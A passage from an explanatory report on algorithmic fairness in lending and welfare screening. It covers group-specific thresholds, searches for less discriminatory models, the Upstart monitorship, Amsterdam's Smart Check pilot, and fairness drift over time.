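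With one threshold for everyone, Black people who wouldn't default were much less likely to qualify than white people who wouldn't default. Demographic parity reversed this gap. The profit figures are illustrative, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account, which is far more common than a default on a new loan. They recommend adjusting thresholds only when the developer can no longer get better features or more data.

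### Random decisions and disparate treatment

Under the coin-toss rule, two people in group A with identical records and a score of 650 can get different decisions, while anyone in group B with that score gets a loan. Equal rates for groups don't give individuals equal chances. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) takes its title from this distinction.

The same person can also get different decisions on different days. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, the Fairlearn tool that implements this method. Identical runs gave different results until Narla fixed the seed that controls the tool's random draws. A lender would also need to store each applicant's draw, or refused applicants could reapply until they were approved.

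Group-specific thresholds may count as disparate treatment in US law, because a person's group directly changes the decision. Under the equal opportunity rule above, an applicant with a score of 620 gets a loan in group B but not in group A. Title VII bars employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a review of one lender, the law firm Relman Colfax states that using a protected characteristic as a variable in a credit model is generally disparate treatment. A threshold that depends on race would be hard to distinguish from such a variable, even if the lender meant to reduce a disparity.

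### A test of ThresholdOptimizer on eight problems

Narla ran the tool in eight evaluations, on subjects ranging from criminal justice to school exams. Each used two or three types of model, for a total of 21 model-dataset pairs. Narla measured the difference in selection rates between the most and least selected groups before and after applying the tool, which is meant to equalize those rates.

| Initial gap | Pairs | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
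|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| About 7 to 9 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The five failures among the large gaps came from problems with measurement or set-up. In four of them, tiny groups determined the result. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could move the Native American selection rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Narla remeasured these gaps using only groups with at least 30 test records.

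The fifth failure involved a random forest, a type of model that can fit its training data almost perfectly. The tool had chosen its thresholds on that data, where the scores looked far more accurate than they would on new people. Narla repeated the test with thresholds chosen on held-out records.

| Model and data | Original result | Check | Result after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 54.5 to 71.4 points | Larger groups only | 38.5 to 18.7 points |
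| Random forest, COMPAS | 56.8 to 71.4 points | Larger groups only | 20.2 to 16.3 points |
| Logistic regression, US income | 30.1 to 34.8 points | Larger groups only | 30.1 to 11.4 points |
| Boosted trees, US income | 30.2 to 37.3 points | Larger groups only | 30.2 to 7.8 points |
| Random forest, pupils' maths results | 23.5 to 36.3 points | Held-out thresholds | 23.5 to 0.7 points |

The evidence that the tool harms nearly fair models is weaker. The four pairs come from only two lending datasets, one of which compares types of business instead of groups of people. The largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, which is still within a tolerance of 5 points.

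A narrower gap can also hide a large change in how many people the model flags. In data from Lending Club, a US loan marketplace, boosted trees flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The tool brought the ratio close to 1, but the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent in every income group, twice the actual default rate. Part of this rise may have occurred because the tool was set to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight, as well as to reduce the gap. Narla didn't test the change to balanced accuracy on its own.

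One independent researcher did this work, and two of the eight evaluations use the same law school records. Counting those records once reduces the 9 successes out of 14 to 6 out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which evaluation is dropped. The two checks are still useful to anyone who adjusts thresholds, because both problems are easy to miss and to fix.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

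A developer who can't use group-specific thresholds can look for a different model. Models with the same accuracy often make different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups are qualified:

| | Mistakes | Accuracy | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Selects 5 unqualified people in A, rejects 15 qualified people in B | 90% | 55% | 35% |
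| Model 2 | Rejects 10 qualified people in each group | 90% | 40% | 40% |

If the employer uses model 1, an applicant could point to model 2 as a less discriminatory alternative. Neither model needs data on group membership to score an applicant.

Developers can produce alternative models by changing the features, the training settings or just the random choices made during training. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes an experiment in which researchers trained thousands of models on random subsets of income, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. These figures compare the extremes among thousands of models, so a short search would find a smaller improvement.

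The developer then plots each candidate's accuracy against its disparity. With invented results:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 84.0% | 14 points |
| P | 83.8% | 9 points |
| Q | 83.0% | 10 points |
| R | 82.0% | 4 points |

The developer can rule out candidate Q because P is both more accurate and less unequal. The choice among the other three depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up. If the audit plan allows a loss of half a point, the developer should choose P. R would narrow the gap by a further 5 points but lower accuracy by another 1.8 points. The decision record should include the rejected candidates so that a court or an auditor can see what was available.

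### Gains that disappear on new data

The smallest measured gap among candidate models is partly due to chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and chance moves each measurement independently by a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest measured gap will be about 5 points on average, but the chosen model's gap on new applicants will be about 10. In practice the errors are correlated, because developers usually test their candidates on many of the same people, but the lowest measured gap is still likely to understate the true one. Developers therefore need three separate sets of records: one to train the candidates, one to choose among them and one to measure the chosen model's gap.

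In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) used this design with random forests that predicted income. They trained up to 100 models, picked the one with the smallest gap on the second set and tested it on the third. On average, training more models reduced the gap on the third set without making predictions worse. But the more models they trained, the less likely they were to have picked the one that was best on new data.

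The same problem affects lawsuits. Once the outcomes are known, someone can write a rule that approves exactly the past borrowers who repaid and every recent applicant. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap in approval rates on the new ones, but it is useless as a lending policy. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court can't identify a less discriminatory alternative from measured results alone. They would require a reasonable expectation that the alternative will be at least as accurate as the existing model on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. A rejected applicant who proposes replacing a simple scorecard with a complicated neural network would need more evidence, because complex models are more likely to fit past data by chance.

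### When to stop searching

Lenders have objected that a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* offers a stopping rule based on two quantities: the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, and the average improvement if it does. After t models, where t is at least 2, the first is at most

1 − (1 + 20(t − 1))^(−1/(t − 1))

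with 95 per cent confidence, however many times the developer checks. The improvement can't be larger than the best gap so far, since a gap can't fall below zero. After 100 models the chance is at most 7.4 per cent. If the best gap is 5 points, one more model would reduce it by at most 0.37 points on average. The developer stops when this figure is too small to justify the cost of training another model.

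The true gain is usually much smaller than the limit. In the experiments, each extra model after about 60 narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and training a model cost about $0.00004 on average. But the researchers used samples of 3,000 records, while a large lender may have millions. Larger datasets make training more expensive and probably make the models more alike, so there would be less to gain from retraining. The rule also covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. A developer who has satisfied it may still find a better model by adding features or correcting the labels.

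Unequal base rates limit how accurate a model with equal selection rates can be. In the reweighing example, where the base rates are 60 and 20 per cent, the limit is 80 per cent. A lender in that example whose model is 75 per cent accurate therefore can't attribute its whole gap in selection rates to the base rates, because they don't rule out an equally accurate model with no gap. The available features may still not be enough to build one.

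Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Finding a nearly optimal model is much easier if the developer knows the true probabilities for the whole population, as their proof assumes. If the law ignores very small improvements, the difficulty of finding the exact optimum is a weak reason not to search.

Developers have limited data and often don't know the outcomes for rejected applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this situation. The null hypothesis is that no better alternative exists, and failing to reject it doesn't prove it true. An alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups, so a model that narrows the gap by becoming less accurate for one group doesn't count.

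### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, a US company that uses models to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that the models' use of information about applicants' education could disadvantage communities of color, and the two groups and Upstart appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

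Relman Colfax, the monitor, found no single variable in Upstart's model that was a close proxy for race. But Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 per cent of white applicants', which triggered a search for alternative models. The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and training settings, retraining the model each time. Under its rules, an alternative could not create a new disparity for another group or make predictions meaningfully less accurate for any group. The monitor checked its preferred alternative for new disparities, but did not check whether its predictions were meaningfully less accurate for any group.

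The monitor also had to decide how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Upstart measured its model's error by splitting the data into several parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the rest. With five parts, the average error had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential scale. The monitor accepted any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points worse, reasoning that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty in its own model.

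| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher, figure not published | At least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Within the monitor's limit | Yes | No |

The profit estimates assume that the predictions of Upstart's existing model are correct, which biases them against any alternative whose predictions differ. Model 2 identified defaulters about as well as the existing model. The monitor would probably have recommended it, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished.

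In a separate test, the monitor compared two simpler models, one less discriminatory than the other. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This suggests small differences in accuracy may not last. But the monitor had used later data, including that quarter, to decide which variables to remove, so the comparison may have favoured the fairer model.

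The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, but not the accuracy standard. Upstart argued that the standard would unacceptably compromise its models. It preferred to test two models on the same data and compare them directly.

Upstart has a good statistical point. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts of the data are 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The alternative's average error, 115, is within one standard error (7 points) of the existing model's 110, even though the alternative is worse on every part. The monitor's limit also depends on how many tests the lender runs. Upstart normally ran at least 15, which would shrink the limit to about 5 points, and model 2 would only just pass.

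The monitor replied that a reliable difference can still be too small to matter. The existing model was built to do well on Upstart's chosen measure, so a fairer model will often do slightly worse on it. The monitor warned that if lenders insist on equal accuracy, they will rarely adopt an alternative and the testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart says its own approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

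The dispute is now less urgent for US personal loans, because the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in July 2026. It still matters for mortgages, hiring and states with their own disparate impact rules. A lender can avoid much of the dispute by deciding, before searching for alternative models, how much accuracy or profit it is willing to lose. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders reuse an existing limit, such as a 5 per cent drop in performance between development data and later data. A lender that tolerates such a drop in ordinary use would struggle to argue that the same drop is unacceptable when it reduces a disparity.

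## A worked case: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected the bias by reweighing the training data, and then tried the model on real applicants, where it was biased in the opposite direction. Such a full public record is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few independent evaluations exist of employment and welfare systems in use.

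Most of the published figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes eight months of tests by investigative journalists. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences didn't change the main findings.

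### The task and the training data

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and payments can be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its screening model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first check, so that investigators would look into fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

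The model could flag an application for investigation but couldn't reject it. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, describes three human steps after a flag: one employee checks whether the application needs investigation, a second investigates, and a third makes the decision.

Smart Check used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can be proxies for ethnicity. They removed age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff could see what raised an applicant's score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 was flagged.

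The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The model therefore learned mostly from cases that someone had already found suspicious. The city also acknowledged that the labels were open to interpretation, so they may have reflected caseworkers' biases.

### One model under four measures

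Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those who didn't need investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
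| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of everyone flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the fourth is worse for Dutch applicants. The gap is 18 percentage points for the false positive rate but only 4 for the false positive share.

The city chose to equalize the false positive share. Officials were most concerned about the harm of an unjustified investigation, and wanted that harm to fall on each group in proportion to its size. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused on the efficiency of the predictions instead of the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an auditor only has to investigate the people the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the auditor would also need to know how many of the people it didn't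 flag had nothing wrong with their applications.

The weakness of the false positive share is that it depends on the base rate:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The published figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants needed investigation. Suppose the city had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7 per cent, to match the Dutch share. A non-Dutch applicant who didn't need investigation would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. The difference between these two measures shrinks when fewer people need investigation, and at 7 per cent of a group they are almost the same.

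### Reweighing the training data

Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one. The city also measured the caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

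The team then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave investigation-worthy cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if the applicant had a non-Western one, and did the reverse for the other cases. It didn't try to correct any other difference.

| Who made the decision | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
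| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighed model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighed model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reweighing almost eliminated the gap it was meant to fix, but it widened another. Among applicants who didn't need investigation, full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than others before reweighing. The city missed the increase because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children. The Algorithm Register entry nevertheless stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". A developer who corrects one difference should therefore measure the others again, including those that were acceptable before.

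The gap in false discovery rates also grew substantially. Unequal base rates generally rule out exact equality on every measure, but a developer can still narrow several gaps at once, as the invented lender did by raising its threshold. Lighthouse Reports is therefore incorrect to claim that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

The figures for the original model provide a counterexample. Suppose the city cancelled a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants:

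| | Non-Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, after cancelling | Dutch, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 39.8% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 32.9% | 25.9% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Three gaps narrow and the fourth stays the same. If better data also let the model replace a few of its wrong flags on Dutch applicants with correct ones, all four would narrow. Cancelling flags at random would also let real errors through, so it would be a poor policy, but the example shows that the increase in Amsterdam wasn't mathematically inevitable.

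### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's project account on openresearch.amsterdam gives April as the start.

The model sent more people to investigators than before, although the city had built it to send fewer. Flagged applications were about as likely as before to contain a real problem. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

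The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, where it reports that the final evaluation found the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives conflicts with the journalists' results. They found that the model flagged more people and was right about the same share of them, which means it also flagged more people wrongly. Their version is better supported, because they published their totals and the city's account gives no figures. The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because a measured gap can be real or due to chance.

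Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the team couldn't rule out discrimination. The city council later agreed. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why the bias reversed

The increase in investigations is the easiest result to explain. If half of the training cases needed investigation but only 7 per cent of real applicants did, and the two kinds of case otherwise looked the same in both datasets, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9 per cent. The threshold was too low for the people the model was now assessing, and the city could have raised it.

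The threshold doesn't explain the bias as well. Gaps between groups can change as a threshold moves, but the published totals cover only one threshold, so they can't show whether a higher one would have removed the bias. Several other explanations are possible:

- **Reweighing went too far.** It shifted flags from non-Western to Western applicants, so it could have overcorrected if the original bias was weaker among the pilot's applicants. This could explain the reversal by nationality. It's a weaker explanation for the reversal by sex, because the city didn't reweigh by sex.
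- **The applicants changed.** At least a year separated the two sets of applications, and the earlier ones date from the Covid-19 pandemic. Testing this would require comparing the applicants' features, which the published totals don't include.
- **The samples were too small.** Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women gives a z of only 1.4, which could easily be chance. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, z would be 2.1, which is significant.
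- **Staff judged the cases differently.** Before the pilot, they reviewed old applications with nothing at stake for the applicants. During the pilot, they investigated people who were waiting for money. If they were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals in live cases, the model would seem to flag those groups wrongly more often. The caseworkers' own errors had the same pattern, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

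The low threshold was therefore probably the main reason for the extra investigations, but the evidence can't separate the possible causes of the bias. Running the original model on the pilot's applications would have shown whether reweighing caused the reversal. Having two investigators judge the same cases independently would have shown how much the labels depended on who applied them.

### What the project's supporters and critics conclude

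Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw it as an experiment that the city was prepared to abandon, and wanted about another year to improve the model. The project was more careful than some others. Rotterdam, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

Supporters also argue that the discrimination continued after the city stopped the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that the city went back to caseworkers who were biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold models to a higher standard than human staff. The city's executive had made a similar argument weeks before the project ended. Its reply to the local audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), opposed a ban on algorithms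 and argued that well-designed ones can reduce bias.

The Participation Council had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agrees that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory and says the council had always said so. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks technical work could not have fixed the model. He warned, for example, that reweighing by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that bias against such combinations of traits would be hard to detect. He also asked why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

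In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026). Benefit recipients may also object to such systems more than officials expect. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which recipients were more sceptical of AI welfare decisions than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust these decisions, and offering a right of appeal made little difference.

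The comparison with caseworkers is a good reason to test both humans and models, but a weak reason to use Smart Check, which identified problem applications no better than caseworkers did. The critics' strongest argument concerns proportionality. When few applications are fraudulent, even a model that treats every group equally can subject many people to needless investigations. That objection also applies to human screening, and abandoning the model did not resolve it.

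Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, sets out plans for a new pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks include people whom neither a caseworker nor a model would have flagged, so they can reveal how many errors each group actually makes, information that Smart Check's training data lacked.

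## Tracking fairness as conditions change

An unchanged model can pass a fairness audit and later fail the same audit because the people it assesses and their circumstances have changed. Fairness drift is a change over time in the difference between groups, whether or not the model has changed. Many models stay in use long enough for this to matter. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of the credit-score models that US mortgage lenders had to use. They dated from the early 2000s, and their replacements won approval only in 2022.

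### How an unchanged model becomes less fair

Distribution shift is a change in the population, or in how its features relate to outcomes, between training and use. It can start in several places:

| What changes | Example for a lender |
|---|---|
| Who applies | More people in group B apply with short credit histories |
| The base rate within a group | A large employer of group B closes, and more of the group default |
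| How features relate to outcomes | Rents rise, so the same income no longer means the same risk |
| People's circumstances, because of the model's own decisions | Borrowers rated as risky pay more interest and default because of it |

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, attributes changes in a lender's applicants to the economy and to people's choices about whether to apply. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of repayers with long credit histories and 40 per cent of those with short ones. If a fifth of group B's repayers have short histories, the group's false positive rate is 16 per cent. If that share rises to half, the rate becomes 25 per cent. The model treats each person as before, but the gap in false positive rates between group B and a group whose mix stayed the same has grown by 9 percentage points.

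Changes in how features relate to outcomes are harder to see in advance. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) measured racial gaps over several test years with the same model architecture. The gap in selection rates varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points, and the gap in true positive rates between about 1 and 8. Both gaps changed most in 2020–2021, when the study simulated a recession and employment features became more important to the predictions. A lender that tolerated gaps of up to 5 points would have passed every year on selection rates but not on true positive rates.

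### When one group's base rate rises

Asiaee and Aryan work out what happens when only base rates change. If p is a group's base rate, the model flags a share TPR of the people with the outcome and a share FPR of the people without it, so

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.2 in both groups, and both start with a base rate of 0.3. Group B's base rate then rises to 0.5.

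| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Predictive parity fails too, because a flag is now more likely to be correct in group B. Equalized odds still holds. Asiaee and Aryan prove that if a model satisfies equalized odds before a pure change in base rates, it also does so afterwards, provided the model and its thresholds stay fixed. Whether the model has become less fair therefore depends on which measure the audit plan specified.

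In the example, each extra percentage point on a group's base rate adds 0.6 points to its selection rate, because the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 0.6. An auditor can use this to calculate a warning level in advance. If group A's selection rate stays at 0.38, the impact ratio drops below 0.8 once group B's selection rate passes 0.475, which happens when group B's base rate passes about 46 per cent.

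Demographic parity can survive a change in base rates, but only in special cases. One is a model that does no better than guessing. The other is a pair of changes that exactly offset each other:

change in p_A × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = change in p_B × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

If group A's base rate also rose to 0.5 in the example, the selection rates would stay equal. But if the model were less accurate for group A, the same rise in both groups would make them differ.

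### When the assumption fails

The theorem assumes that, within each group, people with a given outcome have the same mix of features as before. This is plausible for a disease that becomes more common but keeps the same symptoms. It is less plausible for loan defaults in a recession. Borderline borrowers may then default even though nothing in their applications has changed, so the new defaulters may not resemble the old ones.

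Suppose 20 of every 100 people in group B now default who would previously have repaid, and nobody's recorded features change. The model sees the same applications, so it flags the same 38 people. If it had already flagged 8 of those 20, the results differ sharply from the previous case, even though the base rate has again risen from 30 to 50 per cent:

| Group B | Before | New defaulters resemble old ones | No features change |
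|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 63% | 80% | 84% |

Demographic parity still holds now but equalized odds does not, so an operator who monitored only selection rates would miss the failure. The assumption failed in a different way for the hypothetical lender in the first section, when rising rents changed the recorded debts of people who still repaid.

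Asiaee and Aryan generated synthetic data to satisfy the assumption. In those data, the gap in error rates stayed near 3 points while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 20. This result confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often the assumption holds, so an operator has to check error rates on real outcomes to find out whether the theorem applies.

### Cook County's frozen property values

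Cook County, Illinois, is an example of drift without any change in the system's output. The county reassesses the homes in each area for property tax every three years. It has long assessed cheap homes at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones, so the owners of cheap homes pay a higher effective tax rate.

Liu measured this with the slope of the logarithm of that share against the logarithm of the price. In the southern suburbs the slope was −0.46 in 2017, so if one home sold for half as much as another, the county assessed it at a share of its price about 38 per cent higher. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Because assessed values stayed fixed, the slope moved to −0.38 before any reassessment, and the gap narrowed from 38 per cent to about 30.

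Drift made the system fairer here, but it also distorted later evaluations. The machine-learning model that the county introduced in Chicago in 2021 removed about half of the slope. The same system had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023. Rising prices had already removed part of the slope there, and prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, which left the new values too high. The Chicago result is somewhat uncertain, with a p-value of 0.03 in one version of the analysis and 0.08 in another. Even so, someone who had studied only one of these places would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the algorithm.

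Liu argues that audits should be timed by changes in the market, not by the calendar. Current rules mostly don't work this way. New York City requires a yearly audit of hiring software. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, and a plan for monitoring the system in use, but doesn't specify what should trigger a review. A US court settlement had Meta report to an independent reviewer every four months. With fixed dates, though, nobody can dispute when an audit is due. An operator can keep the yearly audit and add triggers, such as the 46 per cent base rate calculated above.

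### Loans that change the borrowers

A lending decision affects the borrower's finances, and so affects the next application. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this with the average change in a group's credit score:

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the lender approves them, and Δ(x) is the expected change in their score if it does. Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a person's score and defaulting removes 100. A disadvantaged group has 100 members:

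| Chance of repaying | People | Expected change from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +35 points |
| 70% | 20 | +5 points |
| 50% | 60 | −25 points |

As in the first section, a default costs the lender four times what a good loan earns, so it lends only to people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. It approves 20 people, and the group's average score rises by 7 points. Now suppose a fairness constraint makes it approve more, starting with the best risks:

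| People approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +7.0 |
| 40 | +8.0 |
| 70 | +0.5 |
| 80 | −2.0 |

A constraint that raises approvals to 40 per cent helps the disadvantaged group. If the lender approves 80 per cent of another group and has to match that rate, the disadvantaged group is worse off. Liu and colleagues prove that requiring either equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can improve the group's position, leave it unchanged or worsen it. The risk of harm is greater when the disadvantaged group is a small share of applicants, because the lender would rather make some bad loans to a few people than give up many profitable ones. Requiring equal true positive rates can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if its true positive rate was already higher.

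The model covers a single round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless, which weakens this case against fairness constraints. The harm is also less likely if the lender underestimates how many people in the group would repay, and such underestimates are often the reason for imposing a constraint. Liu and colleagues propose instead maximizing the group's average score while limiting the lender's loss of profit. In the example, the lender would then approve 40 people if the limit allowed it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that lets the user cap the probability of getting a model with unfair long-term effects. Both approaches need good information on how decisions affect people, so an operator should record borrowers' later finances as well as whether they repaid.

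### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In its example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

A version of their simplest calculation shows how this can widen a gap. Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would default if predictions had no effect. Suppose also that for every point the predicted rate is above or below 50 per cent, the actual rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction.

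1. The first model predicts 70 and 30 per cent. The resulting interest rates change the actual figures to 75 and 25 per cent.
2. The lender retrains on those outcomes. The new model predicts 75 and 25 per cent, and the actual figures become 76.3 and 23.8 per cent.
3. After more rounds, predictions and outcomes settle at 76.7 and 23.3 per cent.

Retraining now changes nothing, a state that Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The predictions are accurate and would pass a calibration check, but they have widened the gap between the groups from 40 to 53 points. To detect this effect, the lender could give a random sample of borrowers a standard interest rate and compare their default rates with everyone else's.

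Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if small changes to the model have sufficiently small effects on the population and the training objective is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards enough everywhere to have one clear minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that another class of training methods can reach stability without any assumption about how people respond. These methods update continually and guarantee a total error close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This kind of stability concerns prediction error and doesn't limit the gap between groups.

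Decisions can also change the records without changing anyone's behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite research on predictive policing, in which officers watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely and so record more crime there. A model retrained on those records would send officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

### What to record

For each decision, the operator should store the date, model version, threshold, features, score, decision and any human override. It should store group membership separately, with restricted access, and add the true outcome and its date once known. Reviewers need the version numbers to tell drift from an unannounced update. They also need the features to test whether the applicants changed, which is one reason the published totals are not enough to explain the reversal in Amsterdam's pilot.

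Fairness measures differ in the outcomes they require:

| Measure | Whose outcomes the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Selection rates and impact ratio | Nobody's |
| Predictive parity | People the model flagged |
| True and false positive rates | People it flagged and people it didn't |
| Calibration within groups | People at every score |

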